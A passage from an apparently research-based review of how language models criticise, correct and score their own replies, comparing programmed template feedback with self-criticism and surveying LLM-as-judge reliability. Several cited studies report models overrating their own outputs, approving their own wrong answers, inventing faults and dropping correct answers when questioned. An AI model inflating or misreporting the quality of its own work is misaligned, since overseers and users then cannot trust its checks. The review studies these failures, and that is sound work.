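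Saunders and colleagues can still be right that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. They compared criticising an answer with writing a correct one, whereas Tyen and colleagues compared finding a mistake with repairing one that somebody else has found.

Newer experiments also find that both steps are difficult. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding mistakes in students' work even when given the correct solution, so the difficulty isn't only that they can't solve the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies noticing errors as the main bottleneck, but the four open models it tested solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers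 when told only that they were wrong, and just 19.9% when the suspicious words were also highlighted.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a model can even correct errors that it doesn't detect. All three models in this study worked on school mathematics problems, and Li tested them on their own wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with the model's own guess at the location |
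|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many wrong answers as it detected, presumably because it solved the problems again when asked to check them. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is harder to interpret. Li measured detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. Madaan and colleagues also got a very different result from a model of the same family on the same kind of problem: its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference.

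The last column of the table shows a risk of self-criticism. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected errors about half as often when given their own guess about where the error was. Li writes in the abstract that these hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8, and those numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way.

Locating a factual error may not help a model much in correcting it, because finding out that a birthday is wrong doesn't supply the right one. Factual errors may also be harder to notice than slips in reasoning, since a false date in a fluent sentence usually doesn't contradict anything around it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those that begin with doubt alone. Ordinary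 models almost never made corrections from doubt alone, but models trained to reason at length regularly did.

### When the mistake is the model's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that most models are much worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own output than when the same error appears in a user's message. This gap, called the blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. So the models could often correct the error but didn't start looking for it without the added word.

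A designer can make a model more likely to correct its draft by presenting the draft as somebody else's work. In experiments in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models corrected a wrong claim more often when it was labelled as the output of a tool. Self-Refine partly does this by putting the draft into a new prompt as a text to assess.

Experiments with planted errors can make models look better at correction than they are. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several open models. On school mathematics problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. This happened much less often when the reasoning went wrong naturally. The highest rate was 1.9% of all problems, or about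 one in nine of those where that model's reasoning was wrong. A planted arithmetic mistake is probably easier to correct than an error that comes from the model's own misunderstanding.

### Asking for exactly three flaws

Models often approve their own drafts, so some designers require them to find faults. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 to act as "a pedantic quality auditor" and to find "exactly 3 potential inaccuracies, vague statements, or missed requirements" in its own draft. They fixed the number so that the model couldn't give an empty criticism. They then used another prompt to ask it to correct all three.

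The revised version beat the draft in all ten trials, but every trial used the same task, a project plan for a data system, and GPT-5 was also the judge. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may name three matters of style instead of real problems. Because the number is fixed at three, the model also has to invent or exaggerate two faults when a draft has only one, and it leaves out two when a draft has five. In a factual reply, an invented fault could lead the reviser to replace a true statement with a false one.

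Self-Refine includes an example in which GPT-4 invented a fault. One task was to turn a positive restaurant review into a very negative one, and the criticism prompt was "Why is this review not Very negative?", which implies that the review falls short. By the third version, the food was "absolutely revolting", but GPT-4 still objected to the positive words "amazing" and "loved it", which were in the original review but not in the new one.

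Even a mild hint that an answer is wrong can make a model abandon a correct one. In a small test reported in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none after criticism of its reasoning that didn't suggest the answer was wrong.

More checking also brings more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues found that models wrongly faulted correct solutions more often when they checked every step separately than when they judged the whole solution at once. If a critic wrongly objects to a sound step with probability a, and its n checks are independent, then

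chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 5% and 12 steps, the chance is 46%. A long reply with many factual claims would have the same problem if a critic checked them one at a time.

Models tend to miss errors when they aren't pressed to find fault. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether eleven models notice faulty assumptions in users' requests for recommendations. The models wrongly objected to only 0.55% of sound requests but missed about half of the faulty ones. Designers of criticism prompts have to make the same trade-off between false objections and missed errors, although the study didn't test models on their own replies.

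A more precise question can reduce the need for that trade-off. In another Self-Refine task, the model has to write a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given words. The critic has to name the missing words, and the worked examples include "None" as an answer. ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67%, far more than in mathematics. The critic doesn't need to know anything about the subject, because it can compare the sentence with the list.

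## Fixed template messages compared with self-written criticism

A program can check a sentence against a list of required words as well as ChatGPT can, and it can insert the missing words into a message that a person wrote in advance. So a model may not need to write its own criticism. Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in one small experiment, using the customer-service conversations and evidence from the BM25 search:

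| Feedback on the draft | KF1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.07 | |
| Template | 37.41 | 3.34 |
| ChatGPT's own criticism | 37.10 | 3.03 |

Self-criticism produced about nine tenths of the template's gain. Peng and colleagues call the two results comparable and add that self-criticism gives more detailed suggestions. They also "speculate" that it will help more on complex tasks, but they compared the two methods on only one task, so they didn't test this.

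### What a gap of 0.31 points can show

The paper doesn't give a margin of error for these scores, but we can estimate one roughly. If we guess that the difference between the two methods' scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the average difference over the 2,129 validation conversations is 12/√2129, or about 0.26. The gap of 0.31 could then easily be due to chance, while the gains of 3 points could not. Even if the gap is real, it is very small.

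It's also unclear whether the experiment compared only the messages. A low KF1 triggers the template, but for self-criticism Peng and colleagues write only that they prompted ChatGPT to evaluate drafts and suggest improvements. If KF1 was also used to select drafts for self-criticism, the two methods differed only in the message. If ChatGPT chose which drafts to revise, the methods also differed in which drafts they revised, and only the template had the advantage of a trigger that matches the final score.

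The paper includes neither the self-criticism prompt nor any criticism identified as ChatGPT's. Peng and colleagues refer readers to examples, but the customer-service example in the appendix shows only the template. The code might include the prompt, and Peng and colleagues write on Microsoft's website that it is available on GitHub. However, SourcePulse's *LLM-Augmenter*, a third-party listing of the repository, quotes the repository's description as "will provide soon an implementation" and concludes that the implementation isn't there yet.

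The length of the replies that ChatGPT revised after its own criticism is also missing. This matters because long replies tend to score higher on KF1. The earlier formula linking KF1 to length gives a rough estimate of p, the share of a reply's words that come from the labelled passages.

| Feedback | Average length | KF1 | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.65 | 34.07 | 50% |
| Template | 45.07 | 37.41 | 45% |
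| Self-criticism, if replies stayed short | 32.65 | 37.10 | 54% |
| Self-criticism, if replies grew as much | 45.07 | 37.10 | 44% |

Self-criticism may therefore have produced either concise replies that used the evidence more closely or long replies much like those the template produced, since the published score is consistent with both.

Good advice can also lower a reply's KF1. A careful critic of the second Nirala draft might ask how many reviewers took each side. ChatGPT could then write "Two reviewers liked the drink prices and two did not." This is accurate and answers the question better than either of the real drafts. But only three of its ten words ("the", "prices" and "and") appear in the 72 words of evidence, so its KF1 is 6/82, or about 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the draft that used nothing from the reviews.

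Peng and colleagues also tested the loop with parts switched on and off. Sending feedback after every draft improved KF1 but used more queries to ChatGPT. Sending it only after low-scoring drafts worked best, so checking the score first seems to help beyond the effect of the message itself.

### How well KF1 agrees with human judgement

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tests the measure directly. Annotators read 544 answers from four models, each alongside a relevant passage, and marked whether the passage fully supported the answer. The researchers then calculated how closely various automatic scores agreed with these judgements. In the table, higher numbers mean closer agreement, and 0 means no relation.

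| Automatic score | Spearman correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| KF1 | −10.3 |
| Recall: share of the passage's words found in the answer | −13.9 |
| Precision: share of the answer's words found in the passage | 49.8 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 23.9 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 55.0 |

KF1 did slightly worse than a score unrelated to the judgements because it includes recall. One sentence of a long passage can fully support a short answer, but the answer's recall is low because it leaves out the rest of the passage, and this lowers its KF1. Precision doesn't depend on the length of the passage, and counting words by precision alone came close to GPT-4.

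This finding weakens the case for the template's effect in LLM-Augmenter. The estimated p in the earlier table is precision, the better measure, and it fell from 50% to 45% when the program sent the template. The revised replies may therefore have been slightly less grounded than the first drafts. However, the estimate comes from averages and counts only words from the labelled passages, so a reply that faithfully used another review would look ungrounded.

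But the GPT-3.5 result favours programmed tests. As a judge, GPT-3.5, from the same family as the ChatGPT of early 2023, agreed with the annotators less than half as well as a simple word count did. A program that counts the right thing can compete with a model of that period at detecting unsupported replies.

The result may not carry over fully to restaurant reviews. The annotated answers were to factual questions, where one sentence is often enough. A reply about The Nirala should cover several reviews, so some credit for recall makes sense. Also, precision, like KF1, wrongly ranks the reply that contradicts a Nirala review above the fair paraphrase.

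Agreement between word-overlap scores and human judgements varies between tasks. For legal questions in *KoBLEX* (2025), a word-overlap F1 score had a correlation of 61 with human ratings, but ROUGE-L, another overlap score, reached only 32. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) found in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that researchers often report that overlap scores agree poorly with human judgements of factual correctness, and that language models used as judges usually agree with people best. A designer who wants to use KF1 as a gate would need to check it against human judgements on their own task.

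### How much the wording matters

Feedback can help by showing the model that its draft failed, and also by explaining why. Madaan and colleagues tried to separate these effects in Self-Refine by comparing specific criticism with generic criticism and with no criticism. The scores below use a different measure for each task.

| Task | Specific | Generic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
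| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Generic criticism produced 44% of the full gain for code, 72% for sentiment and 71% for acronyms. A vague message can therefore produce much of the gain, but specific criticism did better on all three tasks. In LLM-Augmenter, however, the vaguer message did at least as well as the more specific one.

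The template's first sentence, "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge", doesn't identify the fault, but it directs ChatGPT to the evidence, which the first Nirala draft hadn't used. A detailed criticism may add little when a draft's main fault is that it doesn't use the reviews. Peng and colleagues didn't test "Please generate again" alone, so they didn't measure how much the first sentence contributes.

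*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) did test a message of that kind. Renze and Guven gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a model answered incorrectly, it got another try with one of several kinds of help. In the simplest condition, it was told only that its answer was wrong. In others, it first saw the correct answer and wrote itself some advice, an explanation of the error, or a full solution. A program removed the correct answer from these notes before the model tried again.

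Every kind of help raised every model's score, even just telling the model that its answer was wrong. Explanations, instructions and solutions helped more than general advice or lists of keywords. However, the design made some improvement almost inevitable. Models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so no score could fall. On a question with four options, a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. Renze and Guven also acknowledge that the more detailed notes indirectly reveal information about the answer.

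Detail in the feedback made a large difference on hard problems in a later experiment. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) let models retry wrong answers up to ten times. The feedback was either the fixed message "The answer is wrong!", an explanation by the model itself, or an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini. Both explainers could see the correct answer, and a program masked it if it appeared in the explanation.

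The table shows how many percentage points the final scores rose when GPT-4.1 mini's explanations replaced the fixed message. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.7 | 10.6 |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to eight or ten problems each, which is still large. Results with the models' own explanations generally fell between those with the fixed message and those with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations. This gives some support to Peng and colleagues' guess that detailed feedback matters more on complex tasks. But a chatbot that criticises its own reply to a real user has no answer key, so it has to work out whether the reply is wrong as well as why.

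### When the model also has to judge the draft

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-4's own judgement with a program that is always right. GPT-4 worked on 100 examples of each of four puzzles. Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring involves giving linked points different colours. Blocksworld involves planning how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

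In the self-criticism condition, GPT-4 judged each answer and wrote the feedback. In the others, a program judged the answer and sent a message with varying amounts of detail. For the last column, GPT-4 answered the original question 15 times without feedback, and the program picked out any correct answer. All figures are percentages of questions solved.

| Puzzle | First answer | Self-criticism | Program: "wrong" | Program: first error | Program: all errors | 15 tries, no feedback |
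|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Scores depended most on whether GPT-4 or the program judged the answers. GPT-4's self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, while even a bare "wrong" from the program raised it on all four. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. When it criticised colourings, it cited links that didn't exist and often missed the real violation.

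The paper concludes that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable checker. This seems right for three of the puzzles, since differences of a few points mean little with 100 examples. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while trying without feedback reached only 68% with 15 tries and 72% with 25. A faulty step in a plan may be easier to repair when the feedback names the rule it broke, whereas changing one colour in a graph can cause a conflict elsewhere.

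The comparison with LLM-Augmenter has limits. A program can check a graph colouring perfectly, but nobody has a perfect test of whether a chatbot has summarised reviews fairly. KF1 is a poor substitute for one, so the template loses some of the advantage that programmed feedback has in puzzles. The models are also old, so GPT-4's failures as a judge in 2024 don't show how well a current model would do.

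### Programs can write specific messages too

The LLM-Augmenter experiment compares a vague template with criticism that can be specific, but templates can be specific too. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) includes a template with a blank in it for criticizing code. When the code fails a test, the system fills the blank with the test and the code's result, so the message depends on the draft even though the rest of the wording is fixed.

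A similar template could have helped with The Nirala. The program could have listed the review sentences that shared few words with the draft and asked ChatGPT to take them into account. That message would be more useful than "inconsistent with the knowledge", and no model would have to write it. Comparing words would still not catch a draft that mentioned every review but misreported one.

Precise messages help some models more than others. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write texts that followed rules about length, required words or sentence structure. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words to add or delete, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

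These figures include drafts that were right the first time, so the researchers also gave different models the same drafts to revise. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than three other models of similar size. Some models hardly reacted to the feedback. When Qwen3 30B-A3B received program-generated requests for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more, the median change in length was zero. Failed revisions also tended to repeat earlier drafts word for word.

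The best models in that study could follow an exact message almost perfectly. For them, the harder part of the loop is producing a correct and complete message. *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against a checklist, tested incomplete feedback. When models received feedback on half of the items, they fixed those accurately but struggled with the rest.

Models can improve their answers much more through self-criticism when they have the grading criteria. Over four rounds of revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5 to 75.8 with the criteria, but only to 31.3 without them. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 4.7 to 48.2 with the criteria and fell to 4.6 without them.

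A designer can write many such criteria in advance. For the review questions, the designer could use a fixed message to ask for both sides and the number of reviewers on each. The same instructions could go in the first prompt, which might make the revision unnecessary. *RefineBench* gave the criteria only after the first draft, so its scores don't show how much of the gain depended on a second attempt.

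### Cost and typical failures

Suppose a share f of first drafts fail the check. With a programmed check and a template, the average reply takes 1 + f queries to the model, one for every draft and another for each revision. If the model criticises every draft, the average rises to 2 + f. If a program picks out the failing drafts and the model criticises only those, it is 1 + 2f. When half of the drafts fail, the three averages are 1.5, 2.5 and 2 queries. Every query includes the evidence, so the longer the evidence is, the more text each extra query adds.

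Longer loops have a further cost if the prompt keeps every earlier draft and message. Let B be the length of the original prompt and r the length that each round adds. Over k attempts, the model reads

total input = kB + r · k(k − 1)/2

With B = 500 words, r = 100 and k = 15, the total is 18,000 words, compared with 7,500 for asking the original question 15 times. Detailed criticism increases r, so the model has more text to generate and more to process in every later round.

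| | Template feedback | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | a test, a threshold and a message for each task | a prompt, often with worked examples |
| Repeatability | the same draft and evidence always produce the same message | the judgement and wording can change between runs |
| Detail | only what the program can measure | can name a missing fact or a misleading phrase |
| Typical failure | the test rejects a fair paraphrase or passes a contradiction | the model approves a bad draft or invents a fault |

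The template's failures are easier to find and fix because they are repeatable. If a good reply fails the KF1 test, a developer can run the test again, see which words counted and adjust the threshold. A model's mistaken criticism may disappear on the next run, and changing the prompt to prevent it can cause different mistakes elsewhere. However, adjusting the threshold won't make KF1 detect a stray "not", which a model given both the draft and the reviews might catch.

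## Whether a model's scores of its own replies can be trusted

A model that notices a stray "not" may still give the draft a high score, in which case the gate lets it through.

### Four ways to ask for a score

| Form | Example for a draft about The Nirala | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number on a scale | rate from 0 to 1 how well the reviews support the draft | a description of each level |
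| Yes or no on each claim | do the reviews support the claim that the drinks are overpriced? | a way to split the draft into claims |
| Choice between two replies | which draft reflects the reviews better? | a second draft |
| Probability of "true" | how likely the model is to answer "true" when asked if the draft is right | access to the model's probabilities |

Models' scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Play Favorites* (2025), language models rated their own and each other's outputs, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. With such scores, a passing threshold of 0.8 would probably let most drafts through, and a threshold of 0.95 would separate drafts by very small differences. Self-Refine's rubric, which covers ten qualities, could have the same problem.

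Two models can also score the same answer differently. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7's scores with GPT-5.1's on 220 answers, rated for faithfulness to their sources on a five-point scale. With the scale split at its midpoint, the models agreed on 78.2% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.353.

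Yes-or-no questions avoid the need for a scale, but the result depends on what counts as a claim. RAGAS, a standard scoring tool, measures the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. In a test reported in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), it gave all 20 answers less than full marks, including five that a person had judged clean. It counted advice, simple arithmetic and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. ChatGPT's honest first reply about The Nirala's beer would probably have lost marks for the same reason.

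A model can also miss most errors when it answers yes or no without reasoning first. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 26,803 true sentences and a false version of each, such as one that changed the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey's nationality to Irish. They then asked the model whether each sentence contained misinformation. It caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. The published figures imply that reasoning also increased false alarms, from 4% of true sentences to about 11%. Because the model wrote these errors on request, the results may not apply to errors it makes without being asked to.

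*UDA* (2025) notes that when choosing between two replies, some judges prefer whichever comes first and others whichever comes last. A common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counted two opposite verdicts as a tie. Length can also sway a judge, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limited how long the replies could be. Even with these controls, a choice only ranks the replies, and both may be false.

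The probability of "true" gives finer detail than a bare verdict. *OpenHalDet* (2026) turns it into a risk score:

risk = 1 − P(true)

A draft with a probability of 0.8 has a risk of 0.2. When the probabilities aren't available, the program searches the model's written verdict for words such as "correct" or "incorrect" and sets the risk to either 0 or 1.

This probability can also lean too far towards "true". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a model that leaned strongly towards "yes" when it checked its own answers. The lean wasn't constant, because the model readily rejected clearly wrong answers. But this helps a gate little, since the errors in a fluent draft are usually plausible.

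The wording of the request can also matter. *Grounding Probes*, a 2026 study, tested judges with a single prompt, not adjusted for each model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418 on a measure of how well it separated grounded from ungrounded replies, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple classifier that used a model's internal activity while the model read the reply scored 0.879 to 0.894, better than the same model's answer to a direct question. So a model's internal activity can carry information about groundedness that its verdict leaves out.

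A model can give a different result when asked the same question again. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same model review the same documents in separate sessions. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, only 52.2% were found by both. Averaging several runs reduces this random variation, but it doesn't correct scores that are too high every time.

### Self-bias and how it grows

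Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average gap between a model's scores for its own outputs and their true scores. If ŝᵢ is the score the model can be expected to give output i, and sᵢ is the true score, then for n outputs

bias = (1/n) · Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive bias means that the model overrates its work on average. The bias can be zero even when most of the scores are too high. For example, if a model overrates nine drafts by 1 point each and underrates a tenth by 9 points, its bias is zero.

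To catch such cases, Xu and colleagues also use distance skewness, which measures how lopsided the gaps are around zero. It is 0 when the overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 when the model is off by the same amount in the same direction every time. In the ten-draft example, it is about 0.44.

One study tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The tasks were translating into English from four languages with relatively little training text, writing a text that uses about 30 given words, and solving mathematics problems. The models criticised and revised their outputs for up to ten rounds, and a revision replaced the earlier version only if the model gave it a higher score. All six models overrated their translations. On the other two tasks, where the results cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, this self-bias also grew over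 the rounds.

The true scores for translation mostly came from an automatic measure, but a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba-to-English examples from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds of it. A perfect translation scored 0, and the student took off 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, down to a minimum of −25.

| Model | Human score: before → after | Model's own score: before → after | Self-bias: before → after |
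|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

After ten rounds, all three models gave their translations nearly perfect scores, but the student saw no measurable improvement. (Gemini's first two scores imply a starting bias of 8.38, so one of the published figures is wrong.) Only one person did the scoring, using a correct translation for comparison, which the models didn't have. Part of the gap at the start may reflect how poorly the models understood Yoruba.

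One example shows how a model's score can diverge from the human score. In the correct translation, someone reports having four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first version was "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 mistook the animals' age for their number, changed the mice to rats, and had them develop diabetes instead of recovering from it. The human score and GPT-4's own score for this version were both −11, so the bias was 0.

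The first revision changed "rats without diabetes" to "healthy rats". The human score fell to −12, but GPT-4 raised its own score to −10. The second revision changed the phrase to "non-diabetic rats". GPT-4 gave this translation a perfect 0, while the human score returned to −11. Over the two revisions, GPT-4 replaced words with near-synonyms, changing "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it left the main errors in place.

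Some of this growth would happen even if the model had no preference for revised text, because the loop keeps whichever version scores higher. Suppose two drafts are equally good, and the model is equally likely to score each one 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The kept draft's score will be too high three times out of four, and its average bias will be +0.5 instead of 0.

Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They had models write several translations of the same sentence and pick the one they scored highest, without revising any. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to choose from to 20.9 with 32. A designer could avoid part of the problem by scoring the chosen draft again, since any luck in the first score wouldn't carry over to the second.

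GPT-4 could improve the sentence about the mice when it got accurate criticism. A separate program that had the correct translation gave it the location, type and severity of the errors, but not the corrections. The score from human evaluation then rose from −11 to −2 and finally to −1.

### Whether models prefer their own text

A model that overrates its own output may be a lenient judge that overrates everyone's, so self-bias doesn't show that the model favours itself. Self-preference means rating one's own output above equally good output from others. To look for it, Xu and colleagues had models paraphrase another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Models gave more inflated scores to their own paraphrases, although these were generally worse than the originals. This suggests that a familiar style can raise a score.

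A good model may also prefer its own replies because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B compare its replies with those of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen picked its own in 52.3% of cases, while Llama picked Qwen's in only 50.0%, which looks like self-preference on Qwen's part. But a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's replies in 54.5% of cases, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. (The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human judges on 74 of 100 comparisons in a separate check.)

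*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses questions with known answers, so it doesn't need a panel. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers to mathematics questions with other answers. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the model was right 96.57% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of cases.

Chen and colleagues can report both figures because strong models are seldom wrong. If a model is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons and always picks its own reply, its preference is justified 95% of the time, even though it never detects an error. The 86% matters more for self-criticism because the gate is meant to catch wrong drafts.

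Even that figure doesn't prove favouritism, since a model probably also finds it hard to judge answers to a question it gets wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model. The judges often preferred the substitute to the better answer too. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods went beyond this baseline.

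The remainder varied between models. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly less likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to choose its own, though that result comes from only 20 problems.

A false reply is just as bad for the user whether the judge was biased or lacked knowledge, but the remedies differ. Changing a draft's style might reduce the judge's bias towards its own replies, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

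More recent models still show self-preference on some tasks. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and a program supplied the correct answers. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, but it was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.78.

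A ratio of 20 can come from small percentages, such as a judge wrongly approving 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own. For checks of simple writing instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a margin of error that included no bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.98.

GPT-5 scored its own replies to medical questions 4 to 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Pombal and colleagues also compared scoring formats, using only open models. Self-preference was clearly worst when judges chose between two replies, and it was about the same for numerical scores as for yes-or-no verdicts.

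It isn't clear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results. In Pombal and colleagues' test of writing instructions, more reasoning effort didn't help.

### Finding unsupported statements in dialogue

In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) define groundedness strictly and call it faithfulness. A reply is faithful if it follows from one or more of the supplied passages, so that it must be true if they are.

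In one example, a user asks the chatbot whether it surfs, and the evidence is a definition of surfing. The original reply, written by a person playing the chatbot, begins "I absolutely love to surf", which the evidence doesn't support. In the corrected version, the chatbot says it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then describes what surfers do. The evidence doesn't mention bots either, so a judge has to decide which remarks need support. Trained workers who sorted 500 such replies into categories agreed well but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.75.

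In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested model judges on a much larger set of dialogue replies, about 40% of which contained hallucinations. They also trained a small judge, HalluJudge. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Hallucinated replies caught | Sound replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.6% | 39% | 4% |
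| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 64% | 9% |
| HalluJudge | 86.5% | 68% | 1% |

A judge that approved every reply would have been right about 60% of the time, so GPT-3.5's 73.6% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If used to filter replies, GPT-3.5 would have let through about three in five of the hallucinated ones.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for this test, and HalluJudge learned from labels of the same kind, so part of its lead may come from imitating GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 also wrote more than half of the hallucinated replies on request, and most judges detected those more easily than the ones that arose naturally. The judges might therefore catch a smaller share of hallucinations in real conversations.

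Newer judges match human judgments much more closely in small tests. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with a human annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of 101 claims from AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.2 missed one. However, the researchers chose equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had approved and rejected. If it approves most claims in ordinary use, this sample underrepresents approved claims, which are the only ones that could be misses. *SimXAI* (2026) reports around 90% agreement on whether a dialogue system's replies matched the output of its tools.

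Small models are still less reliable judges. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of verdicts about single sentences in summaries, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. Long replies are also harder to judge than short ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), models classifying their own sentences as hallucinated or not did moderately well on short answers but struggled with long texts.

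### Whether another model judges better than the author

Having a different model judge the draft avoids the risk that the author will repeat its own misunderstanding. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

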